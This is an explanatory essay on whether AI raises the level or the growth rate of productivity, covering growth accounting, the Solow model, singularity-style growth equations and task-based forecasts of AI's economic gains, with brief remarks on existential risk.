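# Whether AI raises the level or the growth rate of productivity, and what each means for existential risk

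## Productivity, its level and its growth rate

Productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. It has risen for about two centuries in the rich countries, and accounts for most of the improvement in their living standards since 1870. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise it further. AI could raise the level of productivity once and permanently, by 10 percent, say, after which growth would continue at its old rate. Or it could permanently raise the growth rate itself. The two can look the same in the statistics for about a decade, but they diverge enormously over a century. The difference matters for existential risk, which is the danger that humanity dies out or loses for good its chance of a worthwhile future, because people who worry about that risk commonly consider faster growth the dangerous case.

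### Measuring productivity by subtraction

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists usually define it through an equation called the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. The number α, between zero and one, determines how strongly output responds to capital. With α at one third, a common choice, 3 percent more capital yields about 1 percent more output. A is TFP, so if A rises by 10 percent, the same people with the same machines produce 10 percent more.

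Nobody can observe A directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and hours of work, and calculate the growth of A as the output growth that capital and hours don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent. Capital contributes a third of 3, or 1 percentage point, and labour contributes two thirds of 1, or about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Economists call this procedure growth accounting and the remainder the residual. The residual includes everything the statisticians failed to count, such as better management and measurement error, which is why an early practitioner called it a "measure of our ignorance".

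The residual turned out to be very large. Robert Solow calculated it for the United States in 1957. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that output per hour of work had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that the residual accounted for about seven eighths of the increase. Giving each worker more capital accounted for only an eighth, less than he had expected. Later work broke the residual into parts, of which rising education was one of the biggest, without changing the broad picture. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) estimates that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, with TFP contributing 2.0 percentage points.

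Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, does the accounting slightly differently from the example above. When productivity rises, investment pays better and firms buy more machines. Jones credits those extra machines to TFP, since they would not exist without it. With α at one third, a 10 percent rise in A raises output per worker by about 15 percent once capital has caught up. Forecasts of AI's effect on TFP and on income per person therefore can't be compared directly, because the same event produces a different number in each.

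### Two kinds of gain

The terms used below come from *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988), which describes how growth theory separates changes in an economy's long-run growth rate from changes that raise or lower its growth path without altering the slope. A level effect is a permanent rise in productivity after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth-rate effect is a permanent rise in the rate at which productivity grows. The light bulb, an example used in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), had a level effect. It made work safer and easier to see, but once every workplace had one, it offered no further direct gains.

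A level effect takes time to spread, and growth is higher than usual during those years, the adoption period, so a level effect can be mistaken for a growth effect. Lucas complained that even sophisticated writers on poor countries confused the two. In the standard theory, open trade raises the level, but these writers had seen countries remove trade barriers and then grow fast, and had concluded that it raises the growth rate. Lucas also pointed out that a level effect adds little to annual growth. If the gain arrives over ten years, removing an inefficiency that lowers output by 5 percent, which he considered enormous, adds only half a percentage point a year during that time and nothing afterward.

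### Why saving more does not mean growing faster for good

The clearest worked case of a level effect is a country that begins to save and invest a larger share of its income, with no new technology. In the growth theory of the 1940s, doubling the saving rate would double the growth rate, at least where there was spare labour. Solow found this implausible and built the model that replaced that theory.

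In Solow (1956), *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, people save a fixed fraction s of output, all of it becomes new capital, and the labour force grows at a rate n. Saving raises capital per worker, while labour force growth lowers it because new workers bring no capital with them. Capital per worker settles at the level where saving is just enough to give new workers as much capital as existing workers have.

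With the Cobb-Douglas function, and with A held at 1 for now, output per worker settles at (s/n)^(α/(1−α)). If α is one third, this is the square root of s/n. In a country that saves 12 percent of its income and whose labour force grows by 3 percent a year, output per worker settles at √4, or 2. If the country doubles its saving to 24 percent, output per worker rises to √8, or about 2.83. That is a permanent gain of 41 percent, but output per worker stops growing once it reaches the new level.

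The extra growth ends because of diminishing returns. When saving first doubles, investment is twice what is needed to equip new workers, so capital per worker starts to rise, which raises income. But each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Saving is a share of output, so it grows more slowly than the stock of machines, while the investment needed to equip the growing workforce rises in proportion to that stock. The surplus investment therefore shrinks to zero.

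How long this takes depends on the model's parameters. In the version that Lucas fitted to American data for 1909 to 1957, half of any remaining gap closes in about eleven years. At that speed, the 41 percent gain would add roughly 1.6 percentage points a year to growth over the first eleven years, 0.8 over the next eleven and 0.4 over the eleven after that. In year five, an economist could easily mistake this temporary increase in growth for a permanent one.

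In real economies A also rises, so income per worker keeps growing in the long run. Its growth rate depends only on technical progress, not on the saving rate. Lucas wrote that a thrifty society ends up wealthier than an impatient one, "but it will not grow faster".

The exception is an economy in which capital has no diminishing returns, so that output is proportional to the capital stock. More saving would then make capital and output grow faster permanently. Growth theorists built many models on this assumption from the late 1980s on. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, Solow acknowledged their appeal, because a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth eventually outweigh any ordinary goal of economic policy. But the result requires exactly constant returns to capital, and he saw neither evidence nor a good theoretical reason for that. If returns diminish even slightly, more saving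 raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, though the rise may be slow and large. Much of the argument over AI similarly depends on whether the activity that AI speeds up runs into diminishing returns.

### The straight line since 1870

Economists often plot long-run income on a ratio scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. On Jones's charts of American income per person, $4,000, $8,000, $16,000 and $32,000 are evenly spaced on the vertical axis. An economy that grows at a constant rate appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. At 2 percent a year, income doubles about every 35 years, so the line takes that long to rise from one of these values to the next.

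On a logarithmic graph of productivity over time, a level effect makes the line steeper during the adoption period, after which it runs parallel to its old course but higher up. A growth-rate effect makes the line permanently steeper, so the gap between it and the old course widens without end. If an economy grows at 2 percent a year, a level effect of 10 percent means it reaches each later level of income about five years sooner than it otherwise would have.

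The chart is famous for how straight the American line is. Jones shows income per person rising from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in inflation-adjusted dollars, a nearly seventeenfold increase at about 2 percent a year. The rate was 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. The Great Depression cut income per person by almost 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. Wynne and Derr extend the series to 2024 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, and get about 1.9 percent.

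To show how steady growth has been, Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the previous half-century of data and extends it to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5 percent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year). Jones used this stability to argue against models in which a permanent change in policy permanently changes growth. If those models were right, the supposed drivers of growth must either have stayed constant or cancelled each other out. He concluded that the record refutes many of these models, including many in which output is proportional to capital.

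Income per person grew at a steady rate through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. Jones (2023) writes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that none of the great automating technologies "accelerated growth during the past 150 years". Computing is the hardest example to dismiss because it advanced so much. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet growth in income per person stayed near 2 percent.

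Anyone who predicts that AI will raise the growth rate is therefore predicting an effect that none of these inventions had. The effect would also be much larger than "one extra percentage point" sounds. If American income per person had grown at 3 percent a year instead of 2 from 1870 to 2014, it would have risen about seventyfold, to over $200,000.

The record of 150 years of steady growth is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the growth rate has changed before. Jones reports that income per person in Western Europe and the United States taken together grew only 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, then 1.24 percent to 1900 and 1.94 percent over the following century. Someone who projected the earlier rate forward in 1800 would have been badly wrong. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) takes the 150 steady years into account and still thinks it "distinctly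 possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

The other reason is that nobody knows what the line would have looked like without the inventions. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may be what kept growth at 2 percent, and *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) makes the same point. If so, the straight line consists largely of level effects, each arriving as the last one faded. The other sources of growth look temporary too. By Jones's accounting, rising education supplied about half a percentage point of the 2 percent since the 1950s, and the growing share of effort going into research supplied another 0.7 points. Neither can rise forever. TFP growth in American private business had already slowed from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in 2003–2022. AI could then do a great deal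 of good just by holding growth at 2 percent, even though the chart would show no change. The "old rate" to which growth returns after a level effect is an assumption, and it may well be too high.

### Adding up the danger

Wynne and Derr extend their chart of American income to 2050 with several hypothetical lines. One continues the trend, another rises steeply as machines come to produce everything, and a third represents human extinction. They see little evidence for either extreme, but the same technology appears in forecasts of both. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguishes two ways AI might cause extinction. Malicious people could use it, for instance to design a lethal virus, or humans could lose control over systems more powerful than they are.

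Two measures of existential risk help in comparing a slow-growing future with a fast-growing one. The hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and it determines the chance of long-term survival. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, cumulative risk grows without limit. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.15, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 87 percent.

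The two futures in that example start with the same hazard and differ only in how it changes afterward. Faster growth could raise the hazard by bringing dangerous technology sooner, but it could also shorten the time people are exposed to that hazard. A claim that AI will raise productivity therefore doesn't settle whether the mechanism behind the increase raises the level of productivity or its growth rate, or how either change would affect the total hazard over time.

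## What each effect does to the path of the economy

Suppose productivity is growing at 2 percent a year when AI arrives, and AI either raises productivity by 10 percent once or permanently adds one percentage point to the growth rate. The table sets productivity at 100 on the day the change begins and, for simplicity, assumes the level effect arrives all at once.

| Years later | No change (2% growth) | 10% level effect | One extra point of growth |
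|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 (10% ahead) | 135 (11% ahead) |
| 25 | 165 | 181 (10% ahead) | 212 (28% ahead) |
| 50 | 272 | 299 (10% ahead) | 448 (65% ahead) |
| 100 | 739 | 813 (10% ahead) | 2,009 (172% ahead) |

These figures assume that growth compounds continuously, as is usual in growth theory. Compounding once a year lowers the last lead from 172 to 165 percent and changes the other figures little.

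Measured in time, the level effect puts the economy about 4.8 years ahead of schedule, and that lead is the same a century later. The extra point of growth gains half a year of ordinary progress every year, which adds up to five years after a decade, about the same as the level effect, and fifty years after a century. To match that fifty-year lead, a level effect would have to nearly triple productivity.

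### The first ten years

Inventions take time to reach every workplace. If the 10 percent gain spreads evenly over ten years, it raises annual growth from 2 percent to about 2.95 percent during that time, compared with 3 percent under the permanent growth-rate effect. The two economies stay within about half a percent of each other in size throughout the decade, a gap that a single mild recession would hide. In the eleventh year, growth falls back to 2 percent in the economy with the one-time gain and continues at 3 percent in the other, which is 11 percent richer by year twenty.

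Faster growth during an adoption period can be mistaken for a permanent rise in the growth rate. An economist who sees ten years of growth at 2.95 percent and assumes that rate will continue for another forty will forecast productivity of 438 in year fifty. If the cause was a level effect, the true figure will be 299.

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off, which makes the error easier to make. Suppose the same 10 percent gain follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and takes ten years to go from a tenth of its eventual users to nine tenths. Growth then climbs from 2.4 percent to 3.0 percent over the first five years and falls back to 2.4 percent over the next five. Someone looking at the data halfway through would see that growth is high and has been rising for five years, even though the only cause is a one-time gain of 10 percent.

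Published forecasts often show AI's boost to growth peaking and then fading. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects more than a dozen forecasts, including one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. In that forecast, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and AI raises productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. If the 2032 rate were permanent, AI would raise productivity by about 9 percent between 2032 and 2075 alone.

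Forecasters add to the confusion by quoting level effects as annual rates. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise the level of American productivity by about 15 percent over roughly ten years, but the figure that usually circulates is "1.5 percentage points a year". Wynne and Derr's central forecast, as The Living Library reports it, is that AI will lift the trend growth of American income per person to 2.1 percent for ten years. Compared with their long-run average of 1.9 percent, that raises the level of income by about 2 percent. According to Fortune (2025), the economists who used the light bulb as their example say more explicitly that the most likely outcome is a noteworthy contribution to the level of labor productivity. When a forecast gives only an annual figure, readers need to know when the extra growth stops.

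### The capital that follows

A 10 percent gain in TFP eventually produces the 15 percent gain in output per worker mentioned earlier, because firms invest more when TFP rises. Output rises by 10 percent straight away. A country that saves a fixed share of its income then saves 10 percent more, which in time gives it 10 percent more capital. With α at one third, the extra capital raises output by about another 3.3 percent, the saving out of that increase eventually adds another 1.1 percent, and so on.

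The general formula comes from the production function y = A · k^α, where y is output per worker and k is capital per worker. In the long run k rises in proportion to y, so y is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). When α is one third, the exponent is 1.5, so a 10% rise in A eventually raises output per worker by about 15.4% (1.10^1.5 ≈ 1.154).

Economists who forecast AI's effects use much the same multiplier. In Cunningham's collection, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get gains in output per worker. The OECD converts 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of annual TFP growth into 0.4 to 0.9 points of annual growth in output per worker. Models with many industries can give a larger multiplier. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which compounds to about 16 percent, and found GDP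 almost 30 percent higher by the end.

Capital is slow to catch up, however. At the speed Lucas fitted to American data, a 10 percent TFP gain spread evenly over a decade leaves output per worker about 11 percent ahead at the end of that decade. The rest of the 15 percent arrives over the following decades. Just after adoption finishes, growth is still about 0.2 percentage points above its old rate, and it returns to that rate gradually, so the end of a level effect may be hard to see in the data.

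The multiplier also applies to a growth-rate effect, so one extra percentage point of growth in output per worker requires only about two thirds of a point of extra TFP growth.

### A forecast that contains both

The best-known side-by-side projection for AI comes from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*. They drew three paths for American productivity over twenty years:

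- Baseline: productivity grows at 1.5 percent a year, the rate that the Congressional Budget Office then projected.
- Level: AI adds 18 percent to productivity over the first ten years, after which growth goes back to 1.5 percent.
- Level+Growth: the same 18 percent arrives, and growth is also one percentage point higher throughout, because AI speeds up innovation.

The 18 percent figure is an illustration based on the assumptions that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that they account for 60 percent of the economy. Over twenty years, productivity rises by about a third on the baseline path and nearly doubles on the Level+Growth path. The paper describes the two AI paths as "barely distinguishable" at first.

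In the Level case, productivity grows at about 3.2 percent a year for ten years, more than twice the baseline rate, and then at 1.5 percent. In the Level+Growth case, it grows at about 4.2 percent a year for ten years and then at 2.5 percent. A decade of doubled growth is therefore compatible with AI having no effect on long-run growth, even though it would feel like a new era to people living through it. Growth falls sharply after the tenth year in both cases, so a slowdown at that point would not show that AI had failed to raise the long-run growth rate.

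Cunningham lists this forecast as 2.8 percentage points of extra annual growth. That figure appears to combine 1.8 points a year that last only a decade with one point a year that is permanent. The sum is right for the first ten years but nearly three times too high after that, when only the permanent point remains.

The argument for a permanent rise in growth is that cognitive workers also invent things. Baily and colleagues argue that if productivity grows at 2 percent and AI makes the people behind that growth 20 percent more productive, growth rises to 2.4 percent "in perpetuity". In any one year, the difference would be small compared with the effects of ordinary booms and recessions. They put the cumulative gain after a decade at 5 percent, though compounding the extra 0.4 percentage points gives about 4 percent. Whether a single improvement in research can raise growth permanently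 depends on how much harder new discoveries become to find. Baily and colleagues also mention a stronger possibility, in which AI is used to improve AI and the growth rate keeps rising.

### Growth that rises with the level

The simplest version of that possibility makes the growth rate proportional to productivity, so that an economy that becomes twice as productive also grows twice as fast. Set productivity, A, at 1 today and let growth start at 2 percent a year:

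growth rate of A = 0.02 · A

The solution, with t in years, is

A = 1 / (1 − 0.02t)

After 25 years the denominator is one half, so productivity has doubled. After 50 years the denominator is zero and productivity is infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, and by its end the economy is growing at 4 percent, so the second takes 12.5 years and the third 6.25. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within 50 years. Growth at a constant rate, however high, never reaches infinity in a finite time.

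Productivity on this path trails the other two for a long time. On the scale of the first table, it stands at 125 after ten years, compared with 134 for the level effect and 135 for the extra point of growth. It overtakes the level effect in year 19 and the extra point of growth only in year 30, when it is growing at just under 5 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. This path crosses that threshold in year 47, about three years before the singularity. Ordinary growth in the first decade is therefore weak evidence against this kind of acceleration. Other accelerating paths would be visible much sooner. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives an example with growth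 of 2 percent in the first year, 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth.

The growth rate does not have to rise in proportion to productivity for the economy to reach a singularity. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) uses a more general equation in which the growth rate is s · y^B, where y is the size of the economy and B measures how strongly size affects growth. The singularity occurs if B is positive, but not if B is zero or negative. If y starts at 1, it comes after 1/(sB) years. With s at 2 percent, that is 50 years if B is 1 and 500 years if B is 0.1.

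In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The day has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. They failed because people chose to have fewer children.

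The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, so the rule that a larger population grows faster had broken down by then. The error did not become obvious in the population total for another 25 years. A total responds slowly to a rise or fall in its growth rate, which is also why a level effect and a growth-rate effect look alike for a decade.

Roodman fitted a version of the equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He estimated B at about 0.55, and the fitted model makes an explosion practically certain, with 2047 as the median year. He doesn't treat this as a forecast. The model also fits recent history badly. When it was fitted only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and every figure since 1990 was low relative to them. The estimates for ancient times are also rough. The long record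 shows that growth has sped up greatly over the millennia, but it is weak evidence that an explosion will happen by any particular date.

No physical quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being true before the singularity. A companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), considers what might prevent the singularity. One possibility is that new technology takes time to spread, whereas the equation assumes that every improvement instantly speeds up the next. If each year's growth rate instead depends on productivity at the start of that year, productivity never becomes infinite. It is still about 18 times its starting value after 50 years and about 575 times after 55, so a one-year delay removes the infinity without making the numbers much more believable.

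Energy and natural resources could impose a harder limit. When Roodman added a resource that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed as the resource ran out. People can also change their behavior, as they did with family size. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population in check.

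A model with a finite-time singularity can still be useful for predicting the direction of growth. Growth will speed up for as long as the feedback from level to growth operates, and something must break that feedback before the date of the singularity. We can't tell from the mathematics what will break it, or whether the economy will by then be three times its present size or a thousand times. The infinity also doesn't show that growth won't accelerate. Steady growth at 2 percent would multiply the economy nearly 500 million times in a thousand years, which is hard to believe too, yet economists use that model daily because it works over the decades they care about. Solow, in a remark that Roodman quotes, still distinguished a quantity that exceeds any bound "before Christmas" from one that does so eventually.

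### Starting from the level

Growth rates are hard to judge by intuition because small differences compound into very large ones. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest working backward, by deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years and then calculating the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich in fifteen years, which sounds like a great deal, takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

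The table extends the conversion to other rates. Only the rows for 4.7 and 16.6 percent are Moll and Imas's own figures.

| Annual growth | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times as rich | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

Moll and Imas had in mind several predictions of very fast growth. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 percent a year. That reading may be too literal, since two doublings in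 a decade would require only about 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, mainly because they expect bottlenecks.

If an economy is to double in fifteen years but grows at only 2 percent a year for the first five, it must grow at 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten. Forecasts that combine gradual adoption with a large gain by a fixed date therefore imply faster growth in the later years than their average rate suggests.

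The exercise is a good check on whether someone means what they say, but it is not evidence about what AI will do. Intuitions about levels can also be wrong. An American in 1870 would probably have dismissed the idea that income per person would rise seventeenfold by 2014, but growth of 2 percent a year was enough to produce that increase.

The size of the economy at a single date also doesn't show which kind of effect produced it. An economy could double in fifteen years because AI had permanently raised its growth rate to 4.7 percent, or because a large level effect had spread through it over those years. After thirty years, people would be four times as rich as at the start if growth continued at 4.7 percent, but 2.7 times as rich if it returned to 2 percent after the first fifteen. It would therefore help to ask Moll and Imas's question about thirty years from now as well as fifteen.

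## Estimating the gain from AI that does existing work

Much of what AI does is work that people already do, such as answering customers' questions, drafting reports and writing routine code. When AI makes this work cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with fewer resources, so productivity rises. Economists estimate the gain from the share of the economy's work that AI makes cheaper and the average cost saving on that work.

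### From cheaper tasks to higher TFP

The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Treat the economy as a long list of tasks, from bookkeeping to bricklaying. GDP is then the sum of each task's price times its quantity, Y = Σ p·y. If AI lets the same workers and machines do slightly more of some tasks, GDP at unchanged prices rises by Σ p·Δy. Dividing by Y gives

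ΔY / Y = Σ (p·y / Y) · (Δy / y)

The first bracket is a task's share of GDP. The second is the productivity gain in that task, which for small changes equals the percentage fall in its cost. Labour and capital have not changed, so the whole increase in GDP comes from TFP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

Cheaper bookkeeping would also change prices and move some bookkeepers into other work, and the formula leaves out both effects. Hulten's theorem justifies this for a competitive economy, where an extra hour of labour is worth the same in every task. If the fall in bookkeeping costs is small, moving an hour from one task to another therefore adds almost nothing to output.

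To apply the theorem to AI, economists replace the long sum with averages:

TFP gain = share of the economy affected × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving

The middle term accounts for tasks that AI could do only at a higher cost than a worker. The rule gives the same estimate whether AI replaces workers or helps them, because it depends only on the cost of the task.

### A worked example

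This became a standard way to forecast AI's effect after Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to test claims of very large gains. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, took his inputs from other people's studies:

- **Share of the economy affected: 20 percent.** Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, rate how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could do. Acemoglu kept the tasks he took to be more than half doable and weighted occupations by their total wages.
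- **Share worth automating: 23 percent.** Svanberg and colleagues estimated this for computer vision, AI that interprets images. Acemoglu applied it to all AI because he had no other source.
- **Average cost saving: 14.4 percent.** One experiment found that ChatGPT made short professional writing tasks 40 percent faster, and another found a 14 percent gain in customer service. The average is a 27 percent saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the affected work, and 0.27 × 0.535 is 0.144.

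The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, so TFP is 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu expects GDP to be 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher, or about half a year of ordinary growth, once firms have invested more in response.

This gain is a level effect. Once firms use AI in the 4.6 percent of work where it is profitable, they have made the 14.4 percent saving and can't make it again. Better AI could add tasks or increase the saving, but only up to a limit. If AI did all the labour in those tasks for free, the formula would give a gain of about 2.5 percent. The formula is accurate only for small changes and understates the gain from one this large, but the true gain would still be limited as long as the economy needed its other tasks.

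Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is too high. The experiments covered tasks that AI can learn easily and whose results anyone can check. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder, because the answer depends on context and AI must learn mostly from what ordinary doctors do. He guessed that at most 73 percent of the affected tasks are easy and that AI saves only 7 percent of labour costs in the rest, which lowers the gain to 0.53 percent. But the experiments tested ChatGPT-3.5 and other early tools, which were much weaker than the systems of 2026.

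### The same formula, ten times the gain

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
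| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the differences all shift the estimate in the same direction, and they multiply. Changing only the first two inputs, which matter most, would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 4.3 percent.

Aghion and Bunel took the 60 percent from a study that rates the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks. That study doesn't measure shares of GDP, so they had to assume that the affected work isn't concentrated in a few industries. Acemoglu's 20 percent leaves out tasks that Eloundou and colleagues scored at 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly 50 percent of a task, but Arnon notes in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that it covers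 anything from 50 to 90 percent. Arnon counts these tasks, gives more weight to the next category up, and gets 40 percent from the same data. That correction alone would double Acemoglu's result to about 1.3 percent.

The disagreement over what is worth automating is about how fast AI gets cheaper. The 23 percent applies at current costs. Aghion and Bunel use a projection by Svanberg and colleagues in which the share reaches about 50 percent after ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent rate for computing. Acemoglu objects that computing is only part of the cost of using AI, since firms also need programmers and data. He tried a decline of 10 percent a year, which raises the share to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. His objection is a good reason to choose a share below 50 percent. But the hardest of his choices to defend is keeping the share at 23 percent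 for a decade, which assumes that AI gets no cheaper to use.

Aghion and Bunel's labour saving differs from Acemoglu's because they included an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster. Acemoglu left it out of his main estimate because the task was so narrow. Later experiments report much bigger gains, but productivity gains have to be converted into cost savings before they are used in this calculation. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies a projected productivity gain of 175 percent by 19.9 percent of tasks and a labour share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent. But a cost saving can't exceed 100 percent, and a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive lowers the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent. Using 64 percent brings the total down to about 7 percent. The paper also doesn't adjust for the share of those tasks that are worth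 automating. If that share is 23 percent, the total falls below 2 percent.

Aghion and Bunel vary their inputs and get estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a central estimate of 0.68. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 American industries separately and finds gains of up to 0.9 points a year over the next decade. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying where researchers disagree than for determining who is right.

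Aghion and Bunel also checked their answer against earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, when factories were adopting electricity, and then fell to 1.4 percent. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent as computers and the internet spread, and then fell to 1.0 percent. If AI repeats either episode, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade. Crediting a technology with the whole rise probably overstates its effect, since other things changed in those years too. Growth fell back both times, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same once the whole economy has adopted AI.

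### Adding a timetable

Acemoglu's formula gives the total gain but not when it arrives. Arnon, writing for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, multiplies that total by an adoption rate, the share of worthwhile tasks in which firms already use AI. He bases the timetable on how quickly workers adopted personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Typically, 40 to 50 percent of workers used such a technology at work within ten years of its launch, and adoption then slowed sharply.

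His other inputs grow over time. AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP at first (the 40 percent figure times Acemoglu's 23 percent) and about 15 percent after two decades. The saving in labour costs rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. The forecast from Cunningham's collection, in full, is as follows:

| Year | Boost to annual TFP growth | TFP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
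| 2025 | 0.01 points | |
| 2027 | 0.09 points | |
| 2030 | 0.18 points | |
| 2032 | 0.2 points (peak) | |
| 2035 | | 1.5% higher |
| End of the 2030s | about 0.1 points | |
| 2055 | | nearly 3% higher |
| 2075 | under 0.04 points, lasting | 3.7% higher |

The lasting boost of just under 0.04 points is technically a growth-rate effect, but it comes from a change in the mix of industries rather than from AI speeding up invention. Industries that use AI heavily, such as software, already had faster productivity growth than the rest, and Arnon expects AI to make them a larger part of the economy, which raises the average. This shift accounts for nearly all of the gain after 2055 and would add less than 4 percent over a century. It may not appear, because when a product gets cheaper and people don't buy much more of it, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the industry becomes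 a smaller part of the economy.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which gives a much wider range of outcomes. It starts from the same task formula and adds investment, unemployment and research. Charles Jones is the growth economist whose charts of American income appeared earlier, and Anton Korinek co-wrote the "Level" and "Level+Growth" projections.

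Their model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. All other occupations, such as construction, feel AI only indirectly. In mid-2026, by the paper's estimate, AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. The three scenarios share this starting point and differ in what happens by the start of 2030:

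| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
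| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
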